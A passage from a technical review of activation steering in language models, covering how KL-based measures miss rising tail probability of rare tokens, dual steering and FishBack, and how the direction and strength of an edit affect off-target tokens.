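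The two KL divergences also increase at different rates. *ToDi* (2025) derives that KL(edited, original) changes by $\ln(p'_v/p_v) + 1$ per unit of probability added to a token. When probability moves from one token to another, the 1s cancel. Moving another 0.1% of the total probability from the likely tokens to the tail therefore adds about 0.0092 to KL(edited, original), but only 0.0010 to KL(original, edited).

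Even KL(edited, original) gives little early warning. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives its gradient with respect to a token's logit:

$$p'_v\left[\ln\frac{p'_v}{p_v} - \text{KL(edited, original)}\right]$$

The factor $p'_v$ keeps this gradient tiny until the token has gained noticeable probability. If an optimiser builds an edit in small steps, the gradient will therefore do almost nothing to stop a tail's probability from rising from one in a million to one in 10,000.

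A full-vocabulary KL still limits the tail mass, but only loosely. If the tail starts with a total probability of one in a million, an edit that keeps KL(original, edited) to at most 0.1 can raise it to 9.5%. An edit that keeps KL(edited, original) to at most 0.1 can raise it to only 1.2%. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which scales its steering vectors down when the prediction moves too far, limits KL(original, edited).

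The blind spot is smaller when the tail starts with more probability. If the tail's probability rises from 0.2% to 2%, KL(original, edited) is 0.014, KL(edited, original) is 0.028 and the Fisher estimate is 0.005. The one-in-a-million example applies to very confident predictions, or to a tail defined to include only extremely improbable tokens.

More generally, KL can miss differences between models that make confident predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. In their construction, both models give nearly all the probability to the same token in each context but arrange the remaining tokens differently. This difference adds little to the KL divergence because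 those tokens have almost no probability in either model.

### KL over the top tokens only

Computing a KL divergence over 262,000 tokens at every position takes time and memory, so some methods use only the $k$ most probable tokens of the original prediction. They renormalise the probabilities of these tokens, dividing them by their sum separately before and after the edit. The resulting KL depends only on the ratios among the $k$ tokens. If all of them lose the same share of their probability to the rest of the vocabulary, the ratios don't change and the KL is zero. In the table above, it would be zero in every row, including the one where the tail holds half the probability, as long as the $k$ tokens are all outside the tail.

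*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves this for distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions. In its example with twelve tokens and $k = 4$, lowering the top four logits by $\ln 6$ triples the tail mass from 20% to 60%. The full KL(original, edited) is 0.335, but the renormalised KL stays at zero. *ResOPD* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the other direction of KL, where the total probability of the top $k$ tokens can take any value when the renormalised KL is at its minimum.

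The renormalised KL is zero for any edit to the final state that is at right angles to all the differences between the $k$ token vectors. With $k = 64$ and a state of 2,048 coordinates, these edits form a space of at least 1,985 dimensions. That count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because most of these directions may hardly affect the tail. At 256 positions in Qwen3-0.6B, Khanbayov and Kurban computed the direction in which tail mass changes fastest. The component of this direction that leaves the renormalised KL at zero had 32% of the direction's length for $k = 64$, 17% for $k = 256$ and 0.3% for $k = 1{,}024$. An edit that raises the tail will therefore often change the ratios among the top tokens too, but this isn't guaranteed.

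Khanbayov and Kurban also trained Llama-3.2-1B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, using only the renormalised KL over 256 tokens. The larger model put 2.2% of its probability in the tail outside those tokens. The small model ended with 7.8% there, compared with 4.7% when it trained on the full vocabulary. Adding the usual loss on the actual next token shrank the gap between the two versions to about a quarter of its size (5.4% against 4.7%). The extra probability went mostly to short, very common fragments such as "re" and "un", so the experiment confirms that the penalty lets the tail grow, but not that it makes rare tokens more likely.

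*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this form. Its method changes a model's weights to correct stored facts, and the penalty is meant to keep predictions unchanged on slightly altered versions of the prompt. The penalty is KL(original, edited), restricted to the original top $k$ tokens and renormalised, with a larger $k$ later in the optimisation. Liu, Chen and colleagues restrict it because the full KL takes more computation and risks constraining low-probability tokens too tightly. The same penalty would be risky for an edit to the hidden state, where a large group of rare tokens can become more likely together. They also measure stability by the cosine between the final hidden states before and after the edit, but a high cosine doesn't rule out a rise in tail mass either.

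*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues for renormalising because, without it, a model can lower its measured KL by moving probability outside the top tokens. It reports better training results with renormalising. *ResOPD* supports the first point for KL(edited, original), which without renormalising is lowest when about 63% of the probability is outside the top tokens. Renormalising removes the incentive to move probability there, but doesn't penalise doing so. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* also adds the trained model's own top ten tokens to the set, which would detect a single rare token that became likely but would miss 10,000 tokens with a probability of 0.001% each.

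A simple fix is to treat all tokens outside the top $k$ as one extra category, which Zucchet and Linderman call a tail bucket. This ignores only how probability is distributed within the tail. In the table's example, it gives the same values as the full KL because the relative probabilities within the tail don't change. It also avoids constraining individual low-probability tokens, since the penalty applies only to their total probability.

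### What to record for each edit

Tail mass is the only one of these measures that directly gives the chance of sampling a formerly improbable token. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes all the logits. KL divergence can't replace tail mass, because it also includes the intended change. Suppose an edit swaps the probabilities of "cup" (73.1%) and "glass" (26.9%) in the milk example. The swap alone gives a KL of 0.46 in either direction. If the edit also raises the tail mass from one in a million to 1%, KL(original, edited) increases only to 0.47 and KL(edited, original) to 0.54.

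Tail mass doesn't reflect changes among the likely tokens, however damaging, and it depends on the cutoff. Its normal level also differs between models. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the median probability outside the top 1,024 tokens was 0.04–0.06% in Qwen3 models, 0.2% in Llama-3.2 and 1.2% in Gemma-3-4B. A tail mass of 1% after an edit would therefore be normal for Gemma-3-4B but about twenty times the usual level for a Qwen3 model. (The Gemma figure also makes it more plausible that the doubtful average for Gemma-2B in the first section was 3.1%.)

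For each edit, it makes sense to record:

- the log-odds between the wanted and unwanted tokens, and their combined probability, before and after the edit
- the tail mass before and after the edit, at the temperature used for sampling but before any cutoff removes tokens
- KL(original, edited) and KL(edited, original) over the full vocabulary
- the tokens that gained the most probability, with their training frequencies
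- the length of the edit relative to the hidden state, mainly so that others can reproduce it.

The tail should consist of the tokens that were improbable before the edit. If the tail is redefined after the edit, a rare token that has risen to 10% no longer belongs to it, and the measure leaves out that increase. The tail should also exclude any tokens that the edit is meant to make likely, because otherwise a successful edit would be counted as a disturbance.

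The editor can also keep the intended change out of the KL by merging each unwanted token with its wanted counterpart before comparing the predictions. Park and colleagues do this with pairs such as "maintain" and "maintains". Shifting probability within a pair then doesn't affect the KL, but probability that moves to a token outside the pair, such as "to", still does. They use KL(original, edited). Adding KL(edited, original) would make the measure more sensitive to rare tokens.

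Generated text is a weaker measure of the disturbance than the full probabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) records how improbable the first 50 tokens of the steered text are under the unedited model. If the sampler draws from the full edited distribution, the expected negative log-probability per token is KL(edited, original) plus the entropy of the edited prediction. An edit that makes the model more confident lowers that entropy, which can offset part of the increase in KL. A single sample can also miss the damage by chance. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, about 60% of 50-token samples contain no tail token.

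The choice of contexts matters as much as the choice of measure. A small share of documents accounted for most of the damage in Xu's study, so the editor should check the worst contexts as well as the average. Entesari and colleagues measured KL on text written by the unedited model, which they note doesn't capture every way steering changes the contexts the model encounters. Repeating the measurements on text written by the edited model covers those contexts, including the ones that follow a rare token.

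## Choosing the direction of an edit

Most edits start from one of three vectors: the token vector of the desired word, the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of contexts, or the weights of a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden state). All three usually change the probabilities of the intended tokens, but they also change the probabilities of unintended ones.

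### What the usual directions also change

As shown earlier, an edit along a token's own vector also raises the logits of other tokens whose vectors have a high dot product with it. A sum of several token vectors includes their shared component once for each vector.

For a difference of means, let $\bar x_1$ be the average normalised final state in contexts where the model expects verbs like "runs", and $\bar x_0$ the average where it expects verbs like "run". Adding $\bar x_1 - \bar x_0$ changes the logit of token $v$ by

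$$w_v \cdot (\bar x_1 - \bar x_0),$$

which is the difference between the token's average logits in the two sets. The edit therefore carries over every difference between the sets, wanted or not. If the "runs" contexts happen to come from less predictable text, where rare tokens trail the likely ones by less, the edit will raise rare tokens too. There is some protection at moderate strength, because adding the difference once to the average "run" state gives the average "runs" state, where rare tokens are presumably still improbable. Adding five times the difference leads to a state that may resemble neither set.

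A probe gives the probability that a hidden state $x$ has a property as $\sigma(\beta \cdot x + b)$, where $\beta$ holds the probe's weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the $\beta$ that best separates the two sets of states and doesn't use the token vectors. Two probes can therefore classify equally well and still have very different dot products with the vectors of thousands of rare tokens.

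### Why a probe is not yet a movement

A probe's weights and an edit are lists of numbers of the same length, but the weights turn a state into a score, while an edit changes the state. If the probe's weights are added to the state as an edit, the effect depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose someone multiplies one coordinate of the state by 10 and divides the same coordinate of every token vector by 10, which leaves all logits the same. The probe's weight for that coordinate must then be divided by 10 to give the same scores, but an edit to that coordinate must be multiplied by 10 to have the same effect.

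Many edits raise the probe's score by the same amount, so choosing one requires another criterion. Ordinary steering uses the shortest edit, which points along $\beta$. Park and colleagues use the edit that changes the prediction least, measured by KL(original, edited), and call this dual steering.

### How dual steering works

Let $\bar w$ be the average of the token vectors weighted by the original probabilities, and $\bar w'$ the same average with the edited probabilities. As the edited state changes, the gradient of KL(original, edited) is $\bar w' - \bar w$. Among all states with a given probe score, the one with the lowest KL must have a gradient along $\beta$, since otherwise some small move would lower the KL without changing the score. Therefore

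$$\bar w' = \bar w + t\beta$$

for some number $t$. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of $\beta$ to the state, while dual steering adds it to the average token vector.

This part of the theorem only requires that a minimum exists. Park and colleagues also prove that the same state best preserves the off-target distribution, in which a pair such as "father" and "mother" counts as one item. That needs two stronger assumptions. Every pair must split its probability between its two forms in the same ratio, and the probe's score alone must determine this ratio. The KL then separates into two parts:

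$$\text{KL(original, edited)} = M \cdot \text{KL}_{\text{split}} + \text{KL}_{\text{off-target}}$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of all the pairs before the edit. The probe score fixes the first part, so minimising the whole minimises the off-target part. In KL(edited, original), $M$ would be the pairs' total probability after the edit, and moving probability away from the pairs would shrink the first part. Park and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary steering shifts probability to unrelated tokens.

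They also found that the assumption about the probe fails in practice. States produced by dual steering typically had lower log-odds for the wanted forms than natural states with the same probe score, so an edit can raise the score partly by changing something other than the log-odds of the wanted forms.

The editor can't simply pick a new average token vector and look up the matching state, because the average has to stay inside the convex hull of the token vectors. Park and colleagues take many small steps instead. A small step $\Delta x$ moves the average by $F\,\Delta x$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, so each step should solve $F\,\Delta x = \varepsilon\beta$ for a small $\varepsilon$. This often has no solution. If "father" and "uncle" hold all the probability, $F$ contains only the difference between their two vectors, and no small step can move the average from "father" towards "mother".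 They therefore solve

$$(F + \alpha I)\,v = \beta$$

with $\alpha = 0.005$, take a step of fixed length along $v$, recompute $F$ and repeat. The added term $\alpha I$, called regularisation, makes a solution always exist. When the prediction is very concentrated, it also makes the first steps spread the probability out, until the wanted tokens have enough of it to influence $F$.

### Tests on Gemma-3-4B

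Park and colleagues collected the tokens that the model samples after phrases such as "I don't want to", and used Claude to match each verb's base form with its third-person, "-ing" and past forms and its French translation. This gave more than 300 pairs. They then ran the model on 10,000 web texts and kept the hidden states at positions where the three most likely next tokens were all in the base group or all in the target group and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They computed two directions from a training portion of these states. One was the difference between the two groups' average states, and the other was the difference between their average token vectors. They steered the remaining base-form states along each direction, with both methods, until the target forms had 99.99% of the pairs' combined probability.

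They measured off-target change in three ways:

- the total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL between the off-target distributions before and after the edit
- the change in each item's reciprocal rank, weighted by its original probability, so that an item falling from first to second place counts for half its probability.

Dual steering did better overall on all three, for both directions. Ordinary steering leaked mostly at intermediate strengths, as in the earlier example where "to" gained probability as the edit shifted the prediction from "maintain" to "maintains".

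An edit that replaces one likely token with another can make other tokens more likely partway through. Suppose "maintain" starts at 99%, "maintains" at 0.01% and all other tokens together at 0.99%. An edit lowers the logit of "maintain" and raises that of "maintains" by the same amount, leaving the other logits unchanged. When the two verbs are equally likely, each has about 33%, and so do the other tokens together. A stronger edit brings the others back down to about 1%. If some direction separates the other tokens from the verbs, dual steering avoids this temporary rise by also pushing against those tokens along the way.

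Ordinary steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution about as well, mostly when it followed the difference between average states. Park and colleagues attribute this to cases where the pairs start with nearly all the probability and keep it during the edit. It is sufficient for every token in a pair to have a higher dot product with the edit than every token outside the pairs. If the tail contains no pair tokens, this condition would also prevent tail mass from rising. It's unlikely to hold for all 262,000 tokens, but sorting them by dot product shows which ones violate it. Even when the KL stayed low, ordinary steering could change the ranking considerably.

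### Extending the method to earlier layers

FishBack, by Wang and colleagues, adapts this approach to earlier layers. If $J$ is again the Jacobian of the layers in between, the predicted KL of an edit $\delta$ at an earlier layer is $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ with $G = J^\top F J$, and the direction that raises the probe's score fastest is $q = J^\top\beta$. Solving $(G + \alpha I)\,\delta = q$ gives the direction of the edit. With no layers in between, this is a dual steering step.

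The solution can be so close to perpendicular to $q$ that the edit would have to be impractically long to reach the target. FishBack therefore fixes the cosine between each step and $q$ at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the two larger models. Calculating all of $G$ would take too much compute for a model with 8 billion parameters, so FishBack computes $J$ only at the starting state and uses only about 50 of the directions that affect the prediction most.

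The tests used three verb endings and selected contexts the same way Park and colleagues did. Each method had to raise the wanted forms to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pairs' probability. The table shows the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
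|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probe-based edit (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| FishBack without $G$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The last row is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows in advance which method will do best on a given context. FishBack did better in about two thirds of those cases. All these figures exclude cases where either method missed the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68–75% of targets, depending on the layer, and the difference of means reached 52–55%.

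The advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues point out that $G$ weights directions more equally there, which leaves less to correct. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because all 18 comparisons were significant at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the deepest layer tested in that model.

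They also tried using $F$ at the earlier layers without the Jacobian, which gave 1.4 to 3.6 times FishBack's off-target KL on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. In the early and middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter models, the resulting direction was almost parallel to $q$, so using $F$ had barely corrected $q$.

FishBack's off-target KL has a serious gap because it covers only tokens outside the pairs, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Like the renormalised KL over the top tokens, it misses any probability that moves from the pairs to all the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Wang and colleagues' selection rule requires three pair tokens that together hold at least 70% of the probability. This contradicts their argument that the measure captures most of the off-target change because the pairs hold little probability in their contexts.

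### Predicting the benefit in advance

The matrix also lets an editor estimate beforehand how much a corrected direction will help. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, defines the cost of a direction $u$ as

$$\Pi(u) = \frac{u^\top G\,u}{(q\cdot u)^2},$$

the predicted disturbance per squared unit of intended change. Here $q$ is the gradient of whatever the edit should increase, such as the log-odds of a true answer against a false one. Dividing the cost of $q$ by the cost of the corrected direction predicts how many times more KL the ordinary edit will cause.

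In about 3,500 measurements on 11 models, the actual ratio was typically 97% of the predicted one. The average within models fell from 92% of the prediction for the smallest edits to 76% for the largest, so the formula overestimates the benefit of large edits.

When Picozzi recomputed both directions after every step, the corrected path accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL. These edits changed the log-odds by at most 0.4, which multiplies the odds by at most about 1.5. FishBack made much larger edits and forced part of every step along $q$, which probably explains some of the difference between its ratios and Picozzi's.

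Picozzi tested larger changes in a knowledge-editing experiment, using 30 records from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts for testing edits, and computing one edit per fact for GPT-2. Both methods raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5 in all 30 cases, but the ordinary edits caused 10.6 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens as the other method's edits (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4).

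Edits can also carry over to new prompts. Picozzi built shared edits from four example prompts and averaged $G$ over four reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. On unseen prompts, these edits moved the average log-odds in the intended direction in all 24 settings. They disturbed the text that followed the reference prompts about three to six times less than ordinary edits. The intended changes were again small, at most 0.2 on the example prompts.

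### What happens to rare tokens

None of these studies measured tail mass. The closest measure is the pairs' total probability in the Gemma test, since anything the tail gains must come from the pairs or from other likely tokens. Dual steering largely preserved that total, so rare tokens can't have taken a large share on average. But a tail that grew from one in a million to 1% would hardly show on the graph. The other two measures are even less sensitive to the tail, because Park and colleagues add a small constant to probabilities before computing the KL and rank only tokens that belong to the most probable 99% at some point along the path.

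Measuring off-target KL is no substitute for measuring tail mass, because KL(original, edited) rises little when very improbable tokens become likely. Dividing by the Fisher matrix can even increase tail mass, because it favours directions along which the likely tokens' logits all move together, which barely changes the prediction at first. Rare tokens' logits may move freely along those directions. There are many such directions, because Wang and colleagues found that in the two larger models the equivalent of only three to six directions out of 4,096 accounted for most of the prediction's response.

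A small example shows the risk. Suppose the most likely token $c$ has the vector $(-1, 0)$ and a probability of 90%, and the target $a$ has the vector $(1, 0)$ and a probability of 9.99%. Ten thousand rare tokens share the remaining 0.01%, and each has the vector $(0, 2)$. Only the first coordinate affects the odds of $a$ against $c$, but the probe's weights are slightly wrong, at $(1, 0.1)$. Each edit continues until $a$ is nine times as likely as $c$.

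| Method | Edit | Tail mass afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | (2.2, 0.2) | 0.016% |
| Dual steering, $\alpha = 1$ | (2.2, 0.4) | 0.021% |
| Dual steering, $\alpha = 0.1$ | (2.2, 1.8) | 0.33% |
| Dual steering, $\alpha = 0.005$ | (2.2, 3.3) | 7.0% |
| The same, but $F$ never recomputed | (2.2, 14.8) | nearly 100% |

Whether dual steering protects against a rise in rare tokens depends heavily on the probe, because dual steering moves the average token vector along the probe's weights. In this example, the second coordinate of that average can rise only if the rare tokens gain probability, so a small error in the probe makes them much more likely. If the probe's weights were exactly $(1, 0)$, dual steering with $\alpha$ close to zero would keep the rare tokens' total probability at 0.01% throughout, while ordinary steering would let it rise to 0.017% on the way.

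Regularisation limits how much the solve can amplify such an error. The solve multiplies each component of $\beta$ by $1/(\lambda + \alpha)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the likely tokens along that component, so one along which they agree exactly is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. In a Gemma-3-4B example, Park and colleagues' figures imply that $\lambda$ was at most about 0.20 at the start. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the solve could therefore amplify an error of this kind up to 41 times as much as a component along which the likely tokens differ most. A larger $\alpha$ is safer for the tail, but it brings the edit closer to ordinary steering and so protects the likely tokens less. FishBack sets $\alpha$ to the median positive eigenvalue of $G$, and Picozzi typically uses 1% of the largest.

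Recomputing the matrix at each step matters more. As the rare tokens gain probability, they gain weight in $F$, which then penalizes further movement towards them more heavily. In the example, this penalty starts to have a clear effect when the tail mass times the squared length of the rare vectors is close to $\alpha$, which happens at a tail mass of about 0.1%. That is early enough to stop the tail from gaining most of the probability, but too late to keep rare tokens out of a long text.

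Using only the most probable tokens to compute $F$ weakens even this protection. Park and colleagues use the top 20,000 at each step and report that the resulting matrix is almost identical to the full one. This is reassuring about likely tokens but not rare ones, because leaving out a group with a total probability of one in 100,000 would barely change the matrix. They choose the tokens again at each step, so rare tokens can enter the calculation as they become more likely. But if 100,000 of them rise together, at most a fifth can be included.

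FishBack uses the top 5,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small and the top 1,000 for the larger models. How much probability this leaves out depends on the context. In ordinary text, Picozzi found that the top 512 tokens held 90% of the probability on average, and that in 94% of contexts the top 1,024 held less than 99%. FishBack's selected contexts are more predictable, so the cutoff probably leaves out less there than elsewhere. Picozzi also describes a way to apply $F$ for the full vocabulary without storing the matrix. This avoids the cutoff, but $F$ still gives rare tokens almost no weight.

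A possible remedy is to compute $F$ as if the rare tokens already had more probability. In the example, the first step with $\alpha = 0.005$ moves the second coordinate 6.7 times as far as the first. If the calculation gives the rare tokens a weight of 1%, the ratio drops to 0.5. With a weight of 10%, the step lowers the second coordinate and makes the rare tokens less likely. None of these studies tried this on a language model. Picozzi's averaging over reference prompts has a similar effect for tokens that are improbable in the edited context but likely in a reference prompt. However, four prompts can cover only a small part of the vocabulary.

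### Removing unwanted components

Another approach is to remove unwanted parts of the edit direction. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits each token vector into the mean, up to 256 learned directions, and a remainder. Many tokens share the learned directions, so an editor can keep those that a group of words has in common and drop the parts specific to each word.

They used five profane tokens to choose directions, subtracted those directions from the hidden state just before scoring, and tested the edit on other profanities. In 23 cases, Qwen3.5-2B initially ranked the profanity above a given alternative. The edit reversed the ranking in all 23, whereas lowering the logits of only the five original tokens reversed it in none.

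A much simpler edit, the average of the same five token vectors, did about as well overall as the learned directions. He et al. compared the two at four strengths, matched by KL. On Qwen3.5-2B, the learned directions reduced the probability of choosing the profanity by 3 to 9 percentage points more than the average did. The average did better at all four strengths on the 0.8B and 9B versions, and each method did better at two strengths on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These results give no general reason to prefer the learned directions, and matching by KL doesn't show which edit left less probability in the tail.

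Removing a component can also affect tokens that seem unrelated to it, because the directions overlap. He et al. removed single directions from the final state and compared the resulting drop in a logit difference with the amount they had attributed to that direction. In three Qwen3.5 models, the drop was typically 1.3 to 1.7 times the attributed amount, and in the two they examined further, overlap with other directions accounted for the excess. So after removing anything from an edit, it's worth recomputing the edit's dot products with the whole vocabulary.

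For rare tokens, the obvious component to remove is the frequency direction $d$. Making the edit perpendicular to $d$ isn't enough, as the earlier four-token example showed. The editor should instead bring the slope $f$ of the logit changes against log-frequency to zero:

$$u' = u - \frac{f}{R^2}\,d$$

Here $R^2$ measures how well $d$ fits the log-frequencies and equals the slope that $d$ produces. In that example, $u = (-1, -1)$ had a slope of −1 and $d = (1, -1)$ fitted perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), so the corrected edit is $u + d = (0, -2)$. It changes the logits by −2, 2, 2 and −2, from the most to the least frequent token, so the changes have no overall trend with frequency.

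None of these four studies tested this correction, but the arithmetic shows that it should help when the slope is clearly more negative than for random edits of the same length and the wanted tokens are about as common as those they replace. If the slope is −0.5 and the wanted word is 100 times rarer than the unwanted one, frequency accounts for 2.3 logits of the intended gain, and the rest of the edit has to be lengthened to compensate for removing it.

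The correction does not prevent flattening, and it does little to stop a group of tokens, such as fragments of source code, from becoming more likely for another reason. For such a group, the editor can subtract the average vector of the likely tokens from the group's average vector and remove the edit's component along the difference. On average, the group then no longer gains on the likely tokens, though individual members still can.

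## Choosing the size of an edit

After choosing a direction, the editor has to decide how far to move the hidden state along it. The edit is $u = s\,u_1$, where $u_1$ is the chosen direction at its original length and $s$ is the strength. If the edit comes after the final normalisation, each unit of strength adds $M_v = w_v \cdot u_1$ to the logit of token $v$. We call $M_v$ the token's rate.

### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

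The multiplication rule gives the speed at which a token's probability changes as the strength grows:

$$\frac{dp_v}{ds} = p_v\,(M_v - \bar M), \qquad \bar M = \sum_t p_t M_t$$

All probabilities here are those at the current strength. A token gains probability while its rate exceeds the average rate $\bar M$, and loses probability once $\bar M$ passes its rate. Strengthening the edit moves probability towards tokens with high rates, so $\bar M$ keeps rising and eventually passes the rate of every token except the one with the highest rate. That token gains probability throughout, and the token with the lowest rate loses probability throughout.

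In the earlier three-token example, the edit adds 0 logits per unit of $k$ to the favourite, 4 to the target and 6 to the rare token. The probability-weighted average of these rates reaches 4, the target's own rate, at $k = 1.63$, where the target's probability peaked.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this rise and fall for a simplified model without layers, in which training sets the final state of each context directly. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups of equal size, called concepts, and let each context contain tokens from only one concept. A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others. They assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The edit is the average state of some contexts with the target concept minus the average state of some without it.

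In this model, a token's rate is its average log-probability in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second, plus a constant that all tokens share. They call this difference the token's log-odds, although it compares one token across two sets of contexts rather than two tokens in one context. The log-odds are positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. As the edit gets stronger, the average rate therefore passes the rates of the off-target tokens first, so their probabilities peak at a lower strength than those of the target tokens. For a large enough edit, the most likely token is always a target token.

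Both conclusions depend on that separation of rates. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think it holds in practice, but it fails if even one off-target token in a vocabulary of 262,000 has a very high rate.

### A rare token with an extreme rate

Even under the theorem's assumptions, a rare token can become more likely than a common one. Suppose a common word of the target concept has probability 5% in target contexts and 0.5% elsewhere. Its rate is $\ln 10 = 2.3$. A rare fragment of the same concept has probability one in a million in target contexts and one in a trillion elsewhere, so its rate is $\ln 10^6 = 13.8$.

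In a context without the concept, an edit of strength 1 makes the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities the same as in a target context, so the fragment is 50,000 times less likely than the word. At strength 2, the fragment is twice as likely as the word. These figures are calculated, not measured. The fragment counts as a target token in the theorem, so the prediction that the concept's total probability rises with strength still holds even as the text fills with fragments.

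Rare tokens can easily have extreme rates because a rate depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and that ratio can be huge even when both are tiny. In a real model, a rare token may also have a high rate by accident, since training does little to make such ratios accurate.

The loss gives little warning of this. For weak edits, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model's average loss on its training data grows with the square of the strength:

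$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx \tfrac12\, s^2 \,\text{Var}(M)$$

The variance is averaged over contexts and weights each token by its original probability, so improbable tokens barely affect it. This is the Fisher estimate from earlier. For stronger edits, the exact increase in the simplified model is the average of KL(original, edited), which is less sensitive to newly likely tokens than KL(edited, original).

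### How the theory fared on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They built each edit from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it, then added the edit at one layer to every position of the prompt.

Of the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200, most rose in probability and then fell as the edit got stronger, and a few rose throughout, as predicted. When the edit was in a middle or late layer, most of these tokens fitted the concept. The top ten for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Some entries were less common or less obviously relevant, such as "fidget" for humour and "widget" for coding. Edits in early layers more often made unrelated tokens likely.

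Other predictions were less accurate. The tokens that dominated at high strength had the most extreme log-odds only when the edit was in the final layer. The share of generated texts that expressed the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, but for some concepts and layers it dipped because punctuation such as "-" or "." had become the most likely token. In one case the early part of the curve was an artefact, because the language model that judged the texts had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil.

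These plots can't show whether tail mass grew, because they track only eight tokens and not the total probability of the 100,000 others. Choosing the eight by their final probability also leaves out any token that caused problems only at moderate strengths.

For real transformers they prove a different limit. As the edit grows, normalisation makes the logits level off towards the dot products of the token vectors with the normalised edit, so in the limit the model makes the same prediction after every prompt. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose on both sides of zero strength and levelled off at high strengths, as this limit predicts.

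An editor can compute the limit without running the model, by normalising $u_1$, multiplying it by the token vectors and applying the softmax. If rare tokens have much of the resulting probability, the edit will make them likely in every context when its strength is high.

### What strong steering does to text

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested edits meant to restore honesty or compassion when a system prompt instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive. One method added a fixed vector at every token. Two others edited only tokens whose states lay on the wrong side of a probe's boundary, either moving the states to a target value or reflecting them across the boundary. The researchers chose the strength and layer that raised the trait most while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. Another language model scored the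 trait and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no edit | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad system prompt, no edit | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target value | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror image | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

At these strengths, the loss of coherence is modest. For compassion, the chosen strength of the fixed vector was 2. At 4 or more, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so most of those replies were probably cut off. In long conversations, the fixed vector also made the model repeat itself more than the other two methods did.

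Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, varied how often they applied an edit, using a random draw at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing half the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from editing all of them. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens edited.

Repetition is a different failure from stray rare tokens. A model stuck in a loop gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens, so its tail mass (the total probability of unlikely tokens) can be close to zero. Sampling from fewer tokens removes rare ones but may make a loop harder to escape. Counting repeated phrases detects loops but misses rare tokens, which seldom occur twice.

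Some damage fits neither description. One example from Eshraghi and colleagues, steered towards fear at every token, contains the clause "But I don still coming back into the forest every day", in which every word is common.

Neither study gives good evidence about rare tokens, because both used sampling settings that suppress them. The coherence study sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Eshraghi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every gap between logits by ten. A token 5 logits below the top token is then only $e^{-50}$ times as likely to be sampled, so even a large rise in tail mass would not show up in the text.

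This matters for another of their results, that the best strength rises as the share of edited tokens falls. Suppose an edit at every token raises the tail's logits by 9.2, which increases the tail's total probability from one in a million to 1%. Editing half as many tokens with 20% more strength would raise the tail's logits by about 11 at each edited token, and its probability to 5.9%. Averaged over all tokens, that is 2.9%, almost three times the 1% from editing every token. Fewer but stronger edits may therefore be good for fluency and still give the tail more probability.

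### Gaining thousands of ranks without appearing

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, provides evidence that pushing a model towards an improbable token does not necessarily put it in the text soon afterwards. The experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which some layers keep a running memory, a matrix that each new token updates. Young edited this memory, not the final hidden state. Each edit was applied at three consecutive updates, using a direction computed from the target token's vector and a size 1.5, 3 or 6 times that of the model's own update. The model then wrote 20 tokens by greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token.

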